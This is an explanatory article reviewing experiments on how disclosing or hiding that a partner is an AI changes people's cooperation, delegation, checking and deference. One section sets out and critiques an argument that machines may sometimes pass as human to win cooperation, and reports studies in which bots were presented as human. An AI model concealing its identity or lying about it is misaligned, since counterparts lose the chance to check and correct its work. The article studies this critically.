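# How disclosing or hiding an AI's identity changes the way people direct and supervise it

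## What it means to disclose an AI's identity, and how the effect is measured

Disclosing an AI's identity means telling a person that they are dealing with an AI or seeing an AI's work. For example, a furniture maker might use an AI agent, a system that takes actions for someone, to run its purchasing. The agent emails a timber supplier about a late order of oak boards and asks whether half the load could ship on Thursday. It signs with the company's name and does not disclose that an AI wrote the email.

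The furniture maker is the agent's operator, which means it deployed the agent and is responsible for what the agent does. The supplier's sales clerk who opens the email is a counterpart, someone who deals with the agent but had no part in deploying it. Often there is also a reviewer, such as a bookkeeper at the furniture maker who checks the week's orders before paying for them. The operator knows the agent is an AI. The bookkeeper probably knows too, but if the agent's orders are in the same folder as her human colleagues' orders, she may not realise she is checking an AI's work. The clerk usually has to guess unless the operator tells him, either by choice or because a law requires it.

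Concealment means either telling the clerk nothing about who wrote the email or telling him that a human wrote it. Researchers therefore need to distinguish the sender's stated identity (what the clerk is told) from its actual identity (what the sender is). Recognition means that the clerk correctly works out, without being told, whether he is dealing with a human or an AI. It limits the effect of disclosure, because telling people that they are dealing with an AI gives little new information to those who had already noticed.

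### Four behaviours that can move separately

Knowing that the other party is an AI might change how much people instruct it, delegate to it, check it and defer to it. Instructing means telling the other party what to do and how. Delegating means handing over work or a decision. Checking means looking over its work or actions, which counts as oversight if the person can also correct or stop them. Deferring means accepting what it says or decides without an independent check. The operator can do all four. The clerk has fewer options. He can check his stock before agreeing to Thursday, or simply agree, but he cannot reconfigure the agent or switch it off.

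People can delegate more to an AI and also check it more, so delegation and checking can't be combined into a single measure of trust in which more trust means more delegation and less checking. Suppose the furniture maker's owner used to let the agent write ten order emails a week and skimmed a couple of them. Now she lets it write all forty and reads every one before it goes out.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) had 2,234 people make advertisements with either another participant or an AI agent. They measured delegation as the share of the text work that the partner did. Among people paired with an AI, those who recognised that their partner was an AI delegated more than those who did not, and made slightly more direct edits to the text. Ju and Aral suggest that the extra edits reflect greater oversight, but this is a guess, since an edit can be a correction or ordinary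 writing. A single trust score would have hidden the fact that delegation and direct editing were both higher in this group.

Attitudes are a poor proxy for any of the four. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that when people talked to a flattering chatbot, the different labels it carried changed what they thought of it but not how much it influenced them. A survey of opinions alone would have made the labels look effective.

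### Three ways to run the experiment

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of disclosure is a label-swap design, in which the other party's behaviour stays the same and only the stated identity varies. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them a piece of advice, and let them guess again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds. Half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. (Both descriptions were true, because the number was an average of earlier participants' guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm.)

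Their measure of deference, weight on advice, is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance they could have moved:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first estimates 143 pounds, then says 153 after seeing advice of 163, has moved 10 of a possible 20 pounds, a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labeled as a person's. Because everyone saw the same advice and the labels were assigned at random, the label caused the difference.

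A label-swap result applies to the behaviour that the researchers fixed, though, and the advice of 163 pounds was excellent (the true weight was 164). The result also depends on people noticing and believing the label. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), where every player was human, the researchers dropped participants who could not recall their opponents' labels and asked the rest whether they had doubted them. It also matters what the AI label is compared with. Logg and colleagues compared it with a human label, whereas the chatbot study compared its plainest banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", with no banner at all. The second comparison is closer to the clerk's situation, but people who open a chat window mostly have a fair idea of what they are talking to, so they may learn nothing from the banner.

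In a partner-swap design, some people knowingly work with a human and others knowingly work with an AI, so the stated and actual identity change together. This is how disclosed AI arrives in a real workplace, and the design gives a sound estimate of the total effect of replacing a human with a disclosed AI. It cannot show how much of that effect comes from the label and how much from the AI's conduct. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching how well the two partners perform. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that did so. People behaved much less generously towards artificial partners (a standardised difference of −0.65, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large), but relied on them under uncertainty about as much as on humans (−0.02).

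In the pooled studies, the measured effect also depended on the method. Participants who only imagined the interaction from a written description rated the artificial partner well below the human on qualities such as rapport and empathy (−0.71), but those who interacted with the partner rated the two about the same (0.08, not significantly different from zero).

The remaining option is a hidden-partner design, in which researchers don't tell participants whether their partner is a human or an AI, and ask afterwards what they believed. In Ju and Aral's study, participants finished the task and then rated the statement "I believe my partner was an AI during the task" from 1 to 7. Because partners were assigned at random, the design shows the effect of an AI's conduct when its identity is not disclosed.

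Comparing people who recognised the AI with those who did not cannot show that recognition caused any difference between them, because recognition was not randomly assigned. People who sent their partner more messages had more chances to notice something odd about the replies, so sending more instructions may have led to recognition, rather than the reverse. Frequent chatbot users may also be quicker to spot an AI and more willing to delegate to it. Ju and Aral counted a rating of 4 or more as believing that the partner was an AI, but 4 is the midpoint of the scale, so undecided people were counted as believing this. By this measure, 94.5% of people with an AI partner identified it correctly, compared with 57.6% of people with a human partner. Counting undecided people this way may explain some of the gap.

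### Separating the label from the behaviour

An invented example shows why the choice of design matters. Suppose researchers send delivery requests to 4,000 sales clerks. Human buyers write half of the requests and an AI agent writes the other half. Within each half, the researchers tell 1,000 clerks that the writer is human and 1,000 that it is an AI. The figures are the percentage of clerks who accept the proposed date without checking their stock.

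| | Stated identity: human | Stated identity: AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual identity: human** | 50 | 40 |
| **Actual identity: AI** | 62 | 52 |

Reading across either row, the AI label lowers acceptance by 10 points. Reading down either column, the AI's way of writing raises it by 12 points (perhaps its emails are clearer). A partner-swap experiment would collect only the two truthful cells, 50 and 52. It would find a difference of 2 points, too small to tell from chance with samples of this size, and might conclude that clerks do not care whether they deal with an AI. In fact they care quite a lot, and the AI's better emails happen to make up for it:

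52 − 50 = (62 − 50) + (52 − 62) = 12 − 10 = 2

A hidden-partner experiment, which has no column here, would give results near 50 and 62 if clerks assume by default that a human is writing. As more clerks recognise the AI, the 62 would fall towards 52.

In this example, the label lowers the figure by 10 points whether a human or an AI wrote the email. If the bottom right figure were 40 instead of 52, the label would lower it by 10 points for a human writer but by 22 for an AI, so there would be no single "effect of the label". The bottom row would then be the relevant one, since a truthful disclosure always concerns an actual AI. Experiments in which every player is human, like the bargaining study, measure only the top row. Applying their results to real AI agents assumes that the label has the same effect in both rows.

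Few experiments test all four combinations of actual and stated identity, human or AI. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues did so for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), and *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) did so for relationship advice.

A study may find no label effect only because its sample was too small. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed to a common pot alongside a bot labelled as either human or AI. The study used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect above a chosen size, and ruled out a label effect larger than 5% of what each player had available to contribute. This is much more informative than "no significant difference", but it applies to a setting where players saw only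 the group's total and could not tell what the bot had done.

### Why older research predicts opposite effects

Three findings from before the current generation of AI shape what researchers expect from disclosure, and they point in different directions.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output in favour of human judgment, even when the algorithm is more accurate. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people make forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would later do, and then choose whether a human's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model forecast more accurately than the humans in all five studies. But people who had watched it make forecasts, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even though 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do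 better. Watching a human err had no comparable effect. If the same holds for the timber order, a clerk who knows he is dealing with an AI will forgive its first wrong delivery date less readily than he would forgive a human buyer's, and will check more from then on.

Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, to give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm, as in the weight-guessing experiment. It predicts that disclosure makes people defer more. The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had seen neither forecaster at work chose the model more often than the human. So the label alone may give an AI an initial advantage that it loses after its first visible error. Appreciation was also weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional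 forecasters.

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated output. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from commission errors, where they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an experiment, students flew a simulated aircraft, some with an automated monitoring aid that did not flag six of 100 events. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six events, and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew the aid could be wrong and their gauges were always right.

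The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. People who underrate a machine evidently may still fail to check it, and on this evidence the bookkeeper who knows that an AI placed the orders might review them less carefully. But the comparison group in this experiment had no helper at all. The students might have been just as lax with a human assistant calling out the alarms, in which case the label "automated" did not cause the effect.

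The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that automation bias affects both experts and novices and that training cannot prevent it. More recent evidence is slightly more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had 236 West Point cadets identify a military target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then reconsider. The cadets were better calibrated than members of the public who did the same task, perhaps because of their training, though the comparison cannot prove that. Kahn and colleagues also note that a person can be free of both automation bias and aversion to algorithms, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

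Which tendency prevails seems to depend heavily on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people favour AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for a personal touch (d = 0.27, a small effect). When either condition fails, they favour humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people prefer AI for sales forecasts but resist it for skin cancer diagnosis, even though it performs well there. Similarly, the clerk might welcome an AI that tracks deliveries but resent one that handles his complaint about an unpaid invoice. Averages across tasks are therefore hard to interpret. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) put the average consumer response to AI at d = −0.21, a mild aversion, and argue that such resistance is often an artefact of how researchers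 study it.

People also perform the same task differently. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that they believed an AI had extracted from company reports. Attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than any demographic factor, with sceptics catching more errors than enthusiasts. If disclosure makes sceptics check more carefully and enthusiasts less carefully, an experiment that averages their results could find no effect even though disclosure changed how both groups worked.

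## Cooperation games with true and false labels

Much of the evidence on disclosure comes from games in which two players can both gain by working together, but each has a reason not to. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, gave players these payoffs:

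| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 5, partner gets 5 | You get 1, partner gets 8 |
| **You defect** | You get 8, partner gets 1 | You get 3, partner gets 3 |

You earn more by defecting, whatever your partner does. You get 8 instead of 5 if your partner cooperates, and 3 instead of 1 if your partner defects. But if both players defect, they get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by cooperating.

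Repeating the game changes the calculation, because your partner can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose your partner will cooperate until you defect and then defect for good, and that after each round the game continues with probability δ. Cooperating earns you 5 in every round. Defecting earns you 8 once and 3 in every round after that. Cooperation pays at least as well when

5 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 3δ ÷ (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (8 − 5) ÷ (8 − 3) = 0.6

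Even a selfish player may cooperate if the game is likely to continue and she expects her partner to react to what she does. Learning that the partner is a machine could change both that expectation and how much she minds taking advantage of the partner.

### Fifty rounds with a bot or a human

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separated the effect of the label from that of the partner's behaviour in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They recruited 698 people in the US and Canada through an online labour marketplace, and each played at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot. The researchers told 170 of the 350 people with a human partner the truth and told the other 180 that their partner was a bot. They told 188 of the 348 people with a bot partner the truth and told the other 160 that their partner was human. The bot ran S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively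 forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

People paired with a bot cooperated 46% of the time, compared with 41% for those paired with a human, regardless of whether their partner was labeled a bot or a human. The gap grew during the game because cooperation between humans declined, while cooperation with the bot, S++, stayed steady.

A bot that passed as human did better than real humans. Disclosing that it was a bot lowered people's cooperation by about ten percentage points. The disclosed bot then did worse than a human whom people knew to be human, and caught up only late in the game, after cooperation between humans had fallen. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in their review of the field, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, still use this experiment as their example of how to distinguish a machine's behaviour from people's reactions to its being a machine.

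In round 1, before anyone had seen the partner move, the label made no significant difference. It did in rounds 2 and 3, even after controlling for the partner's earlier moves. In round 2, a "human" label had about half the effect of the partner having cooperated in round 1 (regression coefficients of 0.47 and 0.98). This might mean that people give a bot the same initial chance as a human and then judge its moves more harshly. But the margin of error for round 1 just includes a gap as large as the one in round 3, so the label may have mattered from the start.

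The gap in cooperation between the labels did not close over 50 rounds. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues take this as evidence that people stayed biased against bots even after playing with a cooperative one. The bot's learning may also have kept the gap open. S++ starts with the payoff of mutual cooperation as its target and lowers that target when its partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for mutual cooperation later. Disclosed bots met more defection, so their targets fell below those of concealed bots. People who knew they were playing a bot therefore probably faced a less cooperative one as the game went on. The label still caused the difference, but some of its effect may have come through the bot's response to early defections.

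As a remedy, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people did better when they treated it like a human. These people behaved essentially the same as those who didn't get the advice. The advice was reasonable, since people who cooperated more with bots also earned more (a correlation of 0.58). But one sentence before a long game is a weak treatment, and showing people the earnings at stake might have worked better. People may also not have misjudged the bot to begin with.

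### Distrust or exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and see no harm in taking advantage of it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations in *Algorithm exploitation*, using games that participants played only once.

In their trust game, player one can end the game with 30 points for each player or let player two decide. Player two then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself and none for player one. She already knows that player one has cooperated, so she runs no risk, and distrust cannot explain her taking the 100. Among people in the role of player two, 75% shared the points when player one was human and 34% did when player one was an AI. Yet they had expected about as much cooperation from the AI (83%) as from a human (79%).

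The pattern was similar but weaker in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, where 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with an AI. People might have defected just to beat the AI, so Karpus and colleagues added the stag hunt, a game in which defecting against a cooperative partner earns you more than the partner but less than you would have earned by cooperating. In that game, cooperation was not significantly lower with the AI (80%) than with a human (86%). People seem to have exploited the AI when doing so earned them more money. They reported guilt after exploiting a human but not after exploiting an AI.

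This may explain why the advice failed. It corrected a belief about which strategy earns more, but people lacked a sense of obligation to the bot. The explanation fits the 50-round game less well, because S++ punishes prolonged defection and so is hard to keep exploiting.

Whether people feel obliged to a machine seems to depend on whom it acts for. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) had 1,198 people play with machine partners. Players reciprocated much more strongly when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew that nobody would. An agent that orders timber for a furniture maker clearly acts for someone, so games in which the machine plays for nobody probably overstate how badly a sales clerk would treat it.

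How much less people cooperate with an AI than with a human also depends on the country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated with AI and humans at almost the same rate (42% and 41%). As player two in the trust game, 56% shared with an AI and 66% with a human, a difference that could be due to chance and is far smaller than the American one. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average, compared with 0.7 among Americans.

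### The argument for permitted concealment

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues asked whether operators should sometimes be allowed to hide that a machine is a machine, if disclosing it would make the machine less useful. They had in mind Google Duplex, a voice assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings and imitated human "ums" and "ahs". They call the problem a trade-off between transparency and efficiency, where efficiency means how much cooperation the machine obtains.

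Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with machines must decide for themselves whether to accept concealment, since anything else would violate their autonomy and dignity. People who know that disclosure impairs these interactions might reasonably accept being deceived if they value the lost efficiency enough. However, they cannot consent case by case, because a machine that asks for permission to pass as human reveals that it is a machine. They would have to agree in advance to a policy that lets machines deceive them in some circumstances. The researchers leave open whether such a policy would be ethical or acceptable to the public.

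Disclosure impairs cooperation with S++, but not with every machine. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the 2019 study, reports an experiment with 1,152 Chinese students. The students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages with that partner before the round. Some partners were GPT-4 agents instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. "Fair" meant balancing their own interest against the common one, with slightly more weight on their own.

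When students knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as other students did with humans (d = −0.11, not significant). They cooperated much less with selfish agents, and also less with cooperative agents (d = −0.52), which never defected. Students paired with cooperative agents were split over whether others would repay the agents' generosity or exploit it. Disclosure may therefore reduce cooperation more for an agent that always cooperates than for one that sometimes resists exploitation. With about 144 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a small drop in cooperation with fair agents.

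Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, also found no penalty once people could talk to the AI. Their 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, and always knew whether they faced an AI or a human. People cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. When they chatted before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with a human partner, but this difference was only marginally significant. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether there would have been a penalty without conversation. The comparison between human and AI partners also ran across two universities, with longer chat windows for the AI.

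Both experiments changed the partner along with the label, so disclosure may still reduce cooperation with a well-behaved AI, even if the AI's behavior makes up for the loss. Hiding its identity would then increase cooperation further. But the case for deception is much weaker if a disclosed AI can already do as well as a human. There is also no case for deception where people cannot trace what each partner does, as in the common-pot game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*. The label in that study also made no detectable difference to whether players cooperated in a one-off prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

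The argument also depends on the people deceived sharing in the gains. They did in the 50-round game, where cooperation and earnings rose together, but they may not when an agent works for someone else. If the furniture maker's agent persuades the clerk to ship half a load on Thursday, the furniture maker gains, while the clerk may have to pay his drivers overtime. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that cooperating is not always the best course and can lead to exploitation.

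They are right that a machine can't ask for permission in the middle of a conversation, but that doesn't mean society has to decide for everyone. The timber supplier could agree in its contract that some of the furniture maker's emails may come from an undisclosed AI. The supplier's clerk would then know that some emails might come from an AI, but not which ones. A society-wide policy would also bind people who would have refused, which conflicts with the requirement that those who deal with machines choose for themselves.

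Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare concealing a bot's identity with blind auditions, in which orchestras put musicians behind a screen so that the jury cannot discriminate by gender. The comparison supports at most withholding an AI's identity, not lying about it. The jury knows that information is missing and is told nothing false, whereas the researchers told 160 people that a bot was human. The researchers also point out that blind auditions make hiring fairer as well as more efficient, but people owe no fairness to machines, and concealing a machine may be disrespectful to the people it deals with.

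If a public policy allowed AIs to conceal their identity, people would also know that any partner might be an AI. If that suspicion reduced cooperation as much as a label does, the policy would eliminate the benefit meant to justify it. The 2019 experiment could not test this because it gave every participant a definite label.

### When players know only that AI is possible

Dvorak and colleagues compared known AI use with possible AI use. Of their 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five two-player games, and the other 647 tried to tell AI decisions from human ones. In every game, ChatGPT could decide on behalf of one player, who still received the payoff. When its use was transparent, the other player made two decisions, one in case the partner decided personally and one in case ChatGPT did. When its use was opaque, the other player made a single decision, knowing that the partner could delegate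 to ChatGPT but not whether she had. Everyone in the experiment therefore knew that AI might be involved, whereas some people in the 2019 experiment were told that a bot was human.

When players knew who was deciding, they treated ChatGPT less well in all five games:

| Game | What players did | Human decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperated | 76% | 70% |
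| Trust game | Sent money that the partner might not return | 74% | 62% |
| Coordination game | Chose the most popular of five answers | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game | Average offer out of 10, which the partner could reject | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Dvorak and colleagues combined all the decisions into an index of their effect on the players' payoffs. The index averaged 0.69 for decisions towards a human and 0.65 for decisions towards ChatGPT, a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The gap was wider, 0.71 against 0.63, when the partner had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT instead of having it assigned at random.

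Players who did not know whether they faced a human or an AI scored 0.71, no lower than the 0.69 of players who knew they faced a human. This held even though they expected others to delegate to an AI, which others did in 41% of decisions. So people who know that an AI may be involved still seem to treat their partner as a human. On this evidence, a policy that permits concealment might keep its benefit.

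Two features of the design call for caution. First, the same person decided once for a human and once for ChatGPT, which draws attention to the contrast and may have widened the gap. Players facing an unknown partner never saw that contrast. Second, players got no feedback between games, so they could not discover how often they had played with an AI. Over a longer period they might become more suspicious, or they might learn that the AI is a good partner, as people did in experiments where they repeatedly chose whom to play with.

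ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, which raised average payoffs in both games even though players cooperated less with it. Most of that gain went to the player facing ChatGPT, not to the person it was acting for, so an operator might find that an agent improves the overall result but mostly benefits the other side. In the coordination game, average payoffs fell, mainly because ChatGPT rarely chose the popular answer.

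People also delegated slightly more when they could do so secretly. They handed 41% of decisions to ChatGPT when the other player would not know, and 38% when the other player would be able to respond to its use. Dvorak and colleagues suggest that people avoided open delegation because they foresaw the worse treatment. Similarly, the furniture maker's owner may give her agent slightly less work if suppliers will know that it is an AI. The overall delegation rates are harder to apply to a workplace, because people who delegated also avoided having to write a justification.

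The 2019 argument had to assume that people would accept being deceived, and ratings from the same participants offer some evidence on this. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated secret delegation slightly more appropriate than open delegation (2.60 against 2.48). They had played both roles, so they knew what it was like to be on the receiving end. But they were rating an announced rule in a game with small stakes, and nobody had lied to them about whom they faced.

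Hiding an AI's identity also fails if the other party can recognize the AI from what it does or writes. When the 647 judges saw only the decisions, they did no better than chance at identifying ChatGPT's, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they also saw a written justification for each decision, they beat chance in four of the five games, because ChatGPT's justifications were more technical than people's. The study used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and newer models may be harder to identify. Still, an agent that sends emails gives its counterparts far more evidence than one that only picks moves in a game.

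### From cooperation to supervision

Choosing to cooperate or defect is different from deferring to a partner or overseeing one. Players in these games could not inspect a partner's move before it counted, correct it or stop the partner. Apart from the choice to delegate to ChatGPT, the games did not measure instructing, delegating, checking or deferring. People also mostly played as counterparts rather than operators, so the games offer little evidence on how operators treat their own agents.

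A ten-point drop in cooperation therefore does not mean that people watch a disclosed bot more closely. In the trust game, the AI had already cooperated, so people who kept all the points were not protecting themselves against it. Distrust probably does contribute to lower cooperation in other settings. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, players expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from humans, and a reduced willingness to reciprocate did not explain the lower payoffs. But a player who distrusts her partner can only defect, while a clerk who distrusts an email proposing Thursday can check his stock and still agree. Disclosure could make him check more without making him less cooperative.

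High cooperation is just as ambiguous, although Anwar and Georgalos found a hint of reduced vigilance. They estimated which strategies best described people's choices when players could chat before every round. Against a human, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the partner's previous move (40%). Against the AI, tit-for-tat was absent, and the most common strategy was to cooperate unconditionally (40%, compared with 15% against a human), which doesn't require keeping track of what the partner does. But GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so players who would have retaliated often behaved the same as those who never would. Across the experiment, people who had threatened to punish a defection did so only about half the time when one occurred.

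For the same reason, the trade-off between transparency and efficiency leaves out a possible drawback of concealment. Suppose the clerk would catch a wrong delivery date only if he knew that an AI had written the email. Concealment removes that check, but a measure of cooperation would count his quick agreement as a gain. To measure both effects, a game would need a partner that sometimes makes mistakes, and players who can pay to inspect its moves and overrule them.

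## Choosing between human and AI partners

In the games described so far, researchers assigned each player a partner, but outside the laboratory people often choose their own. If the furniture maker's owner needs a table delivered, she can email two hauliers and hire one based on their replies, or deliver the table herself. One of the replies may come from a haulier's AI agent, which makes the owner that agent's counterpart. She has to judge from two short emails which haulier will do what it promises.

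*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on choosing between human and AI partners, with 975 people from the UK and the US. When labels showed which candidates were AIs, people chose the AIs less often at first and more often later.

### One round of the game

Each round has one selector and two candidates. The selector starts with 10 points and sends the same question to both candidates. Both candidates write a reply, and all three players see the replies. The selector then invests her 10 points in one candidate or keeps them. If she invests, the points triple to 30, and the chosen candidate returns as many of the 30 as it likes. The other candidate gets nothing.

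Suppose she asks how many points each candidate will return. Candidate A, a bot, promises 19, and candidate B, a human, promises 15. Before they learn whom she chose, A sets its return at 19 and B sets his at 11. If she invests in A, she ends the round with 19 points and A keeps 11. If she invests in B, she ends with 11 and B keeps 19. If she keeps her points, she has 10 and the candidates have none. At the end of the round she sees both returns, including any she turned down.

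Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers gave the bots the rules but no strategy, and the bots had no memory of earlier rounds. Everyone was anonymous and the pairings changed every round, so selectors could not track how any individual behaved over time. They could only learn how candidates behaved in general, or how candidates of a recognisable kind behaved.

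### Hidden bots and misplaced credit

Participants in Study 1 were not told that some candidates were bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for the human candidates, so investing in a typical human earned barely more than keeping the points. The bots' returns also varied less and matched their promises more closely. Yet selectors chose a human in 45% of rounds and a bot in 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

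Selectors' expectations explain why. Each round, after reading the replies, selectors estimated how many points each candidate would return. On average, they expected 13.7 points from bots, which was 5.4 too low, and 12.8 from humans, which was 1.4 too high. In groups with only human candidates, their estimates were about right.

Selectors' error about humans grew during the game. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two studies, reports that selectors' expectations of human candidates were fairly accurate at first. They expected 11.8 points and the humans returned 12.9. By the last round they expected 13.7 and the humans returned 9.7. The bots' generosity had apparently improved the humans' reputation while the humans were becoming less generous. When Jiang and colleagues controlled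 for the return that selectors expected, whether a candidate was a bot had no detectable effect on their choices. This suggests that selectors did not avoid the bots for some other reason, such as disliking how they wrote.

The selectors would have done better by always picking the longer reply. The bots' replies averaged 120 characters and the humans' 48, so selectors following this rule would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one. They would have picked the more profitable candidate in 76% of all rounds, but they actually did so only 63% of the time, even in the second half of the game. The rule is easier to find if you already know which replies came from bots, and it gave no advantage in the human-only groups.

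Many participants did suspect that bots were present. At the end of Study 1, 83% of people in the mixed groups thought that at least one player was a bot, but so did 55% of people in the groups that had none. A vague suspicion of this kind doesn't help a selector who is looking at two particular replies. (Most people in Ju and Aral's study recognised their AI teammate, but they had a whole shared task to judge from.)

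When the bots' identity was hidden, selectors still earned more in the mixed groups than in the human-only groups because they sometimes picked a bot, but they missed much of the possible gain. The human candidates benefited from the concealment, since selectors chose them about as often as in the human-only groups even though half of their competitors were now far more generous.

### What the labels changed

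In Study 2, Jiang and colleagues told all 300 participants that some candidates could be bots. Half also saw an icon beside each candidate identifying it as a human or a bot. The game lasted ten rounds. Study 3 repeated this with another 300 people and 18 rounds.

| | Chose a bot | Chose a human | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1, hidden, all rounds** | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| **Study 2, labeled, rounds 1–2** | 36% | 53% | 11% |
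| **Study 2, labeled, rounds 6–10** | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| **Study 3, hidden, rounds 10–18** | 50% | 41% | 9% |

When labels identified the bots, participants initially preferred humans by 17 percentage points, but by the second half of the game they preferred bots by 15 points. Both differences only just reached statistical significance in Study 2, which had 15 groups per condition, but Study 3 found the same initial bias and reversal.

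In the first two rounds, selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans. They passed over the bots even though they expected, if anything, more from them, so distrust does not explain the initial bias. Nor were they exploiting the AI, as people did in the trust game described earlier, because a selector gains nothing by avoiding a generous bot. Perhaps they preferred to give a human the chance to earn something, which would fit the finding by von Schenk and colleagues that people treat a machine better when a human receives its earnings.

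When partners were labeled, selectors learned over the course of the game to expect more from bots than from humans. By the final round of Study 2, they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from humans. They still underestimated the bots, but only by 1.8 points. They also came to expect that bots would return what they had promised and that humans would return less. These better estimates made their choices more profitable. On average, selectors with labels earned 2.7 points less than the best available choice would have given them, compared with 3.9 points less for selectors without labels.

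In Study 2, participants who saw no icons knew that some candidates might be bots, but they still chose bots and humans about equally often and made the same errors as in Study 1. This matters for the policy of permitted concealment discussed in the previous section, because Dvorak and colleagues' evidence for that policy came from players who got no feedback between games. Jiang and colleagues' participants did get feedback, but a general warning was not enough to help them use it well.

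In Study 3, however, hidden bots also overtook humans over 18 rounds, so more experience can evidently partly make up for a missing label. Selectors in both conditions chose humans less often as the game went on, but those with labels switched to bots, while those without labels more often kept their points. People whose estimates had been less accurate were also more likely to keep their points. If the same happened outside the laboratory, prolonged concealment could make people less willing to deal with either humans or AI.

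The human candidates mostly did not offer more in response to the competition. In the labeled groups of Study 2, they returned less as the game went on, which made up for being chosen less often. Since nobody could recognise individuals, a generous human improved the reputation of humans in general but bore the whole cost alone. Over the longer Study 3, returning less no longer made up for being chosen less often, and the human candidates' earnings fell.

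### Separate records for humans and AIs

Jiang and colleagues explain these results with a standard model of learning in which people adjust an expectation by a fraction of each surprise. A selector has one expectation for humans and one for bots. When she invests in a bot, the surprise is the difference between what it returns and what she expected from bots, and she updates both expectations:

new expectation for bots = old expectation for bots + a × surprise

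new expectation for humans = old expectation for humans + b × surprise

Here a is how strongly she learns about the kind of candidate she chose, and b is how much of the credit or blame she extends to the other kind. When she invests in a human, the same equations apply with the two kinds swapped.

Suppose a selector expects 13 points from everyone and has a = 0.3. She invests in a bot that returns 19, 6 more than she expected. If the bot is labeled and b is zero, she now expects 14.8 from bots and still expects 13 from humans. Next she invests in a human who returns 11, 2 less than she expected, so her expectation for humans falls to 12.4. After two rounds, she expects 2.4 points more from a bot than from a human.

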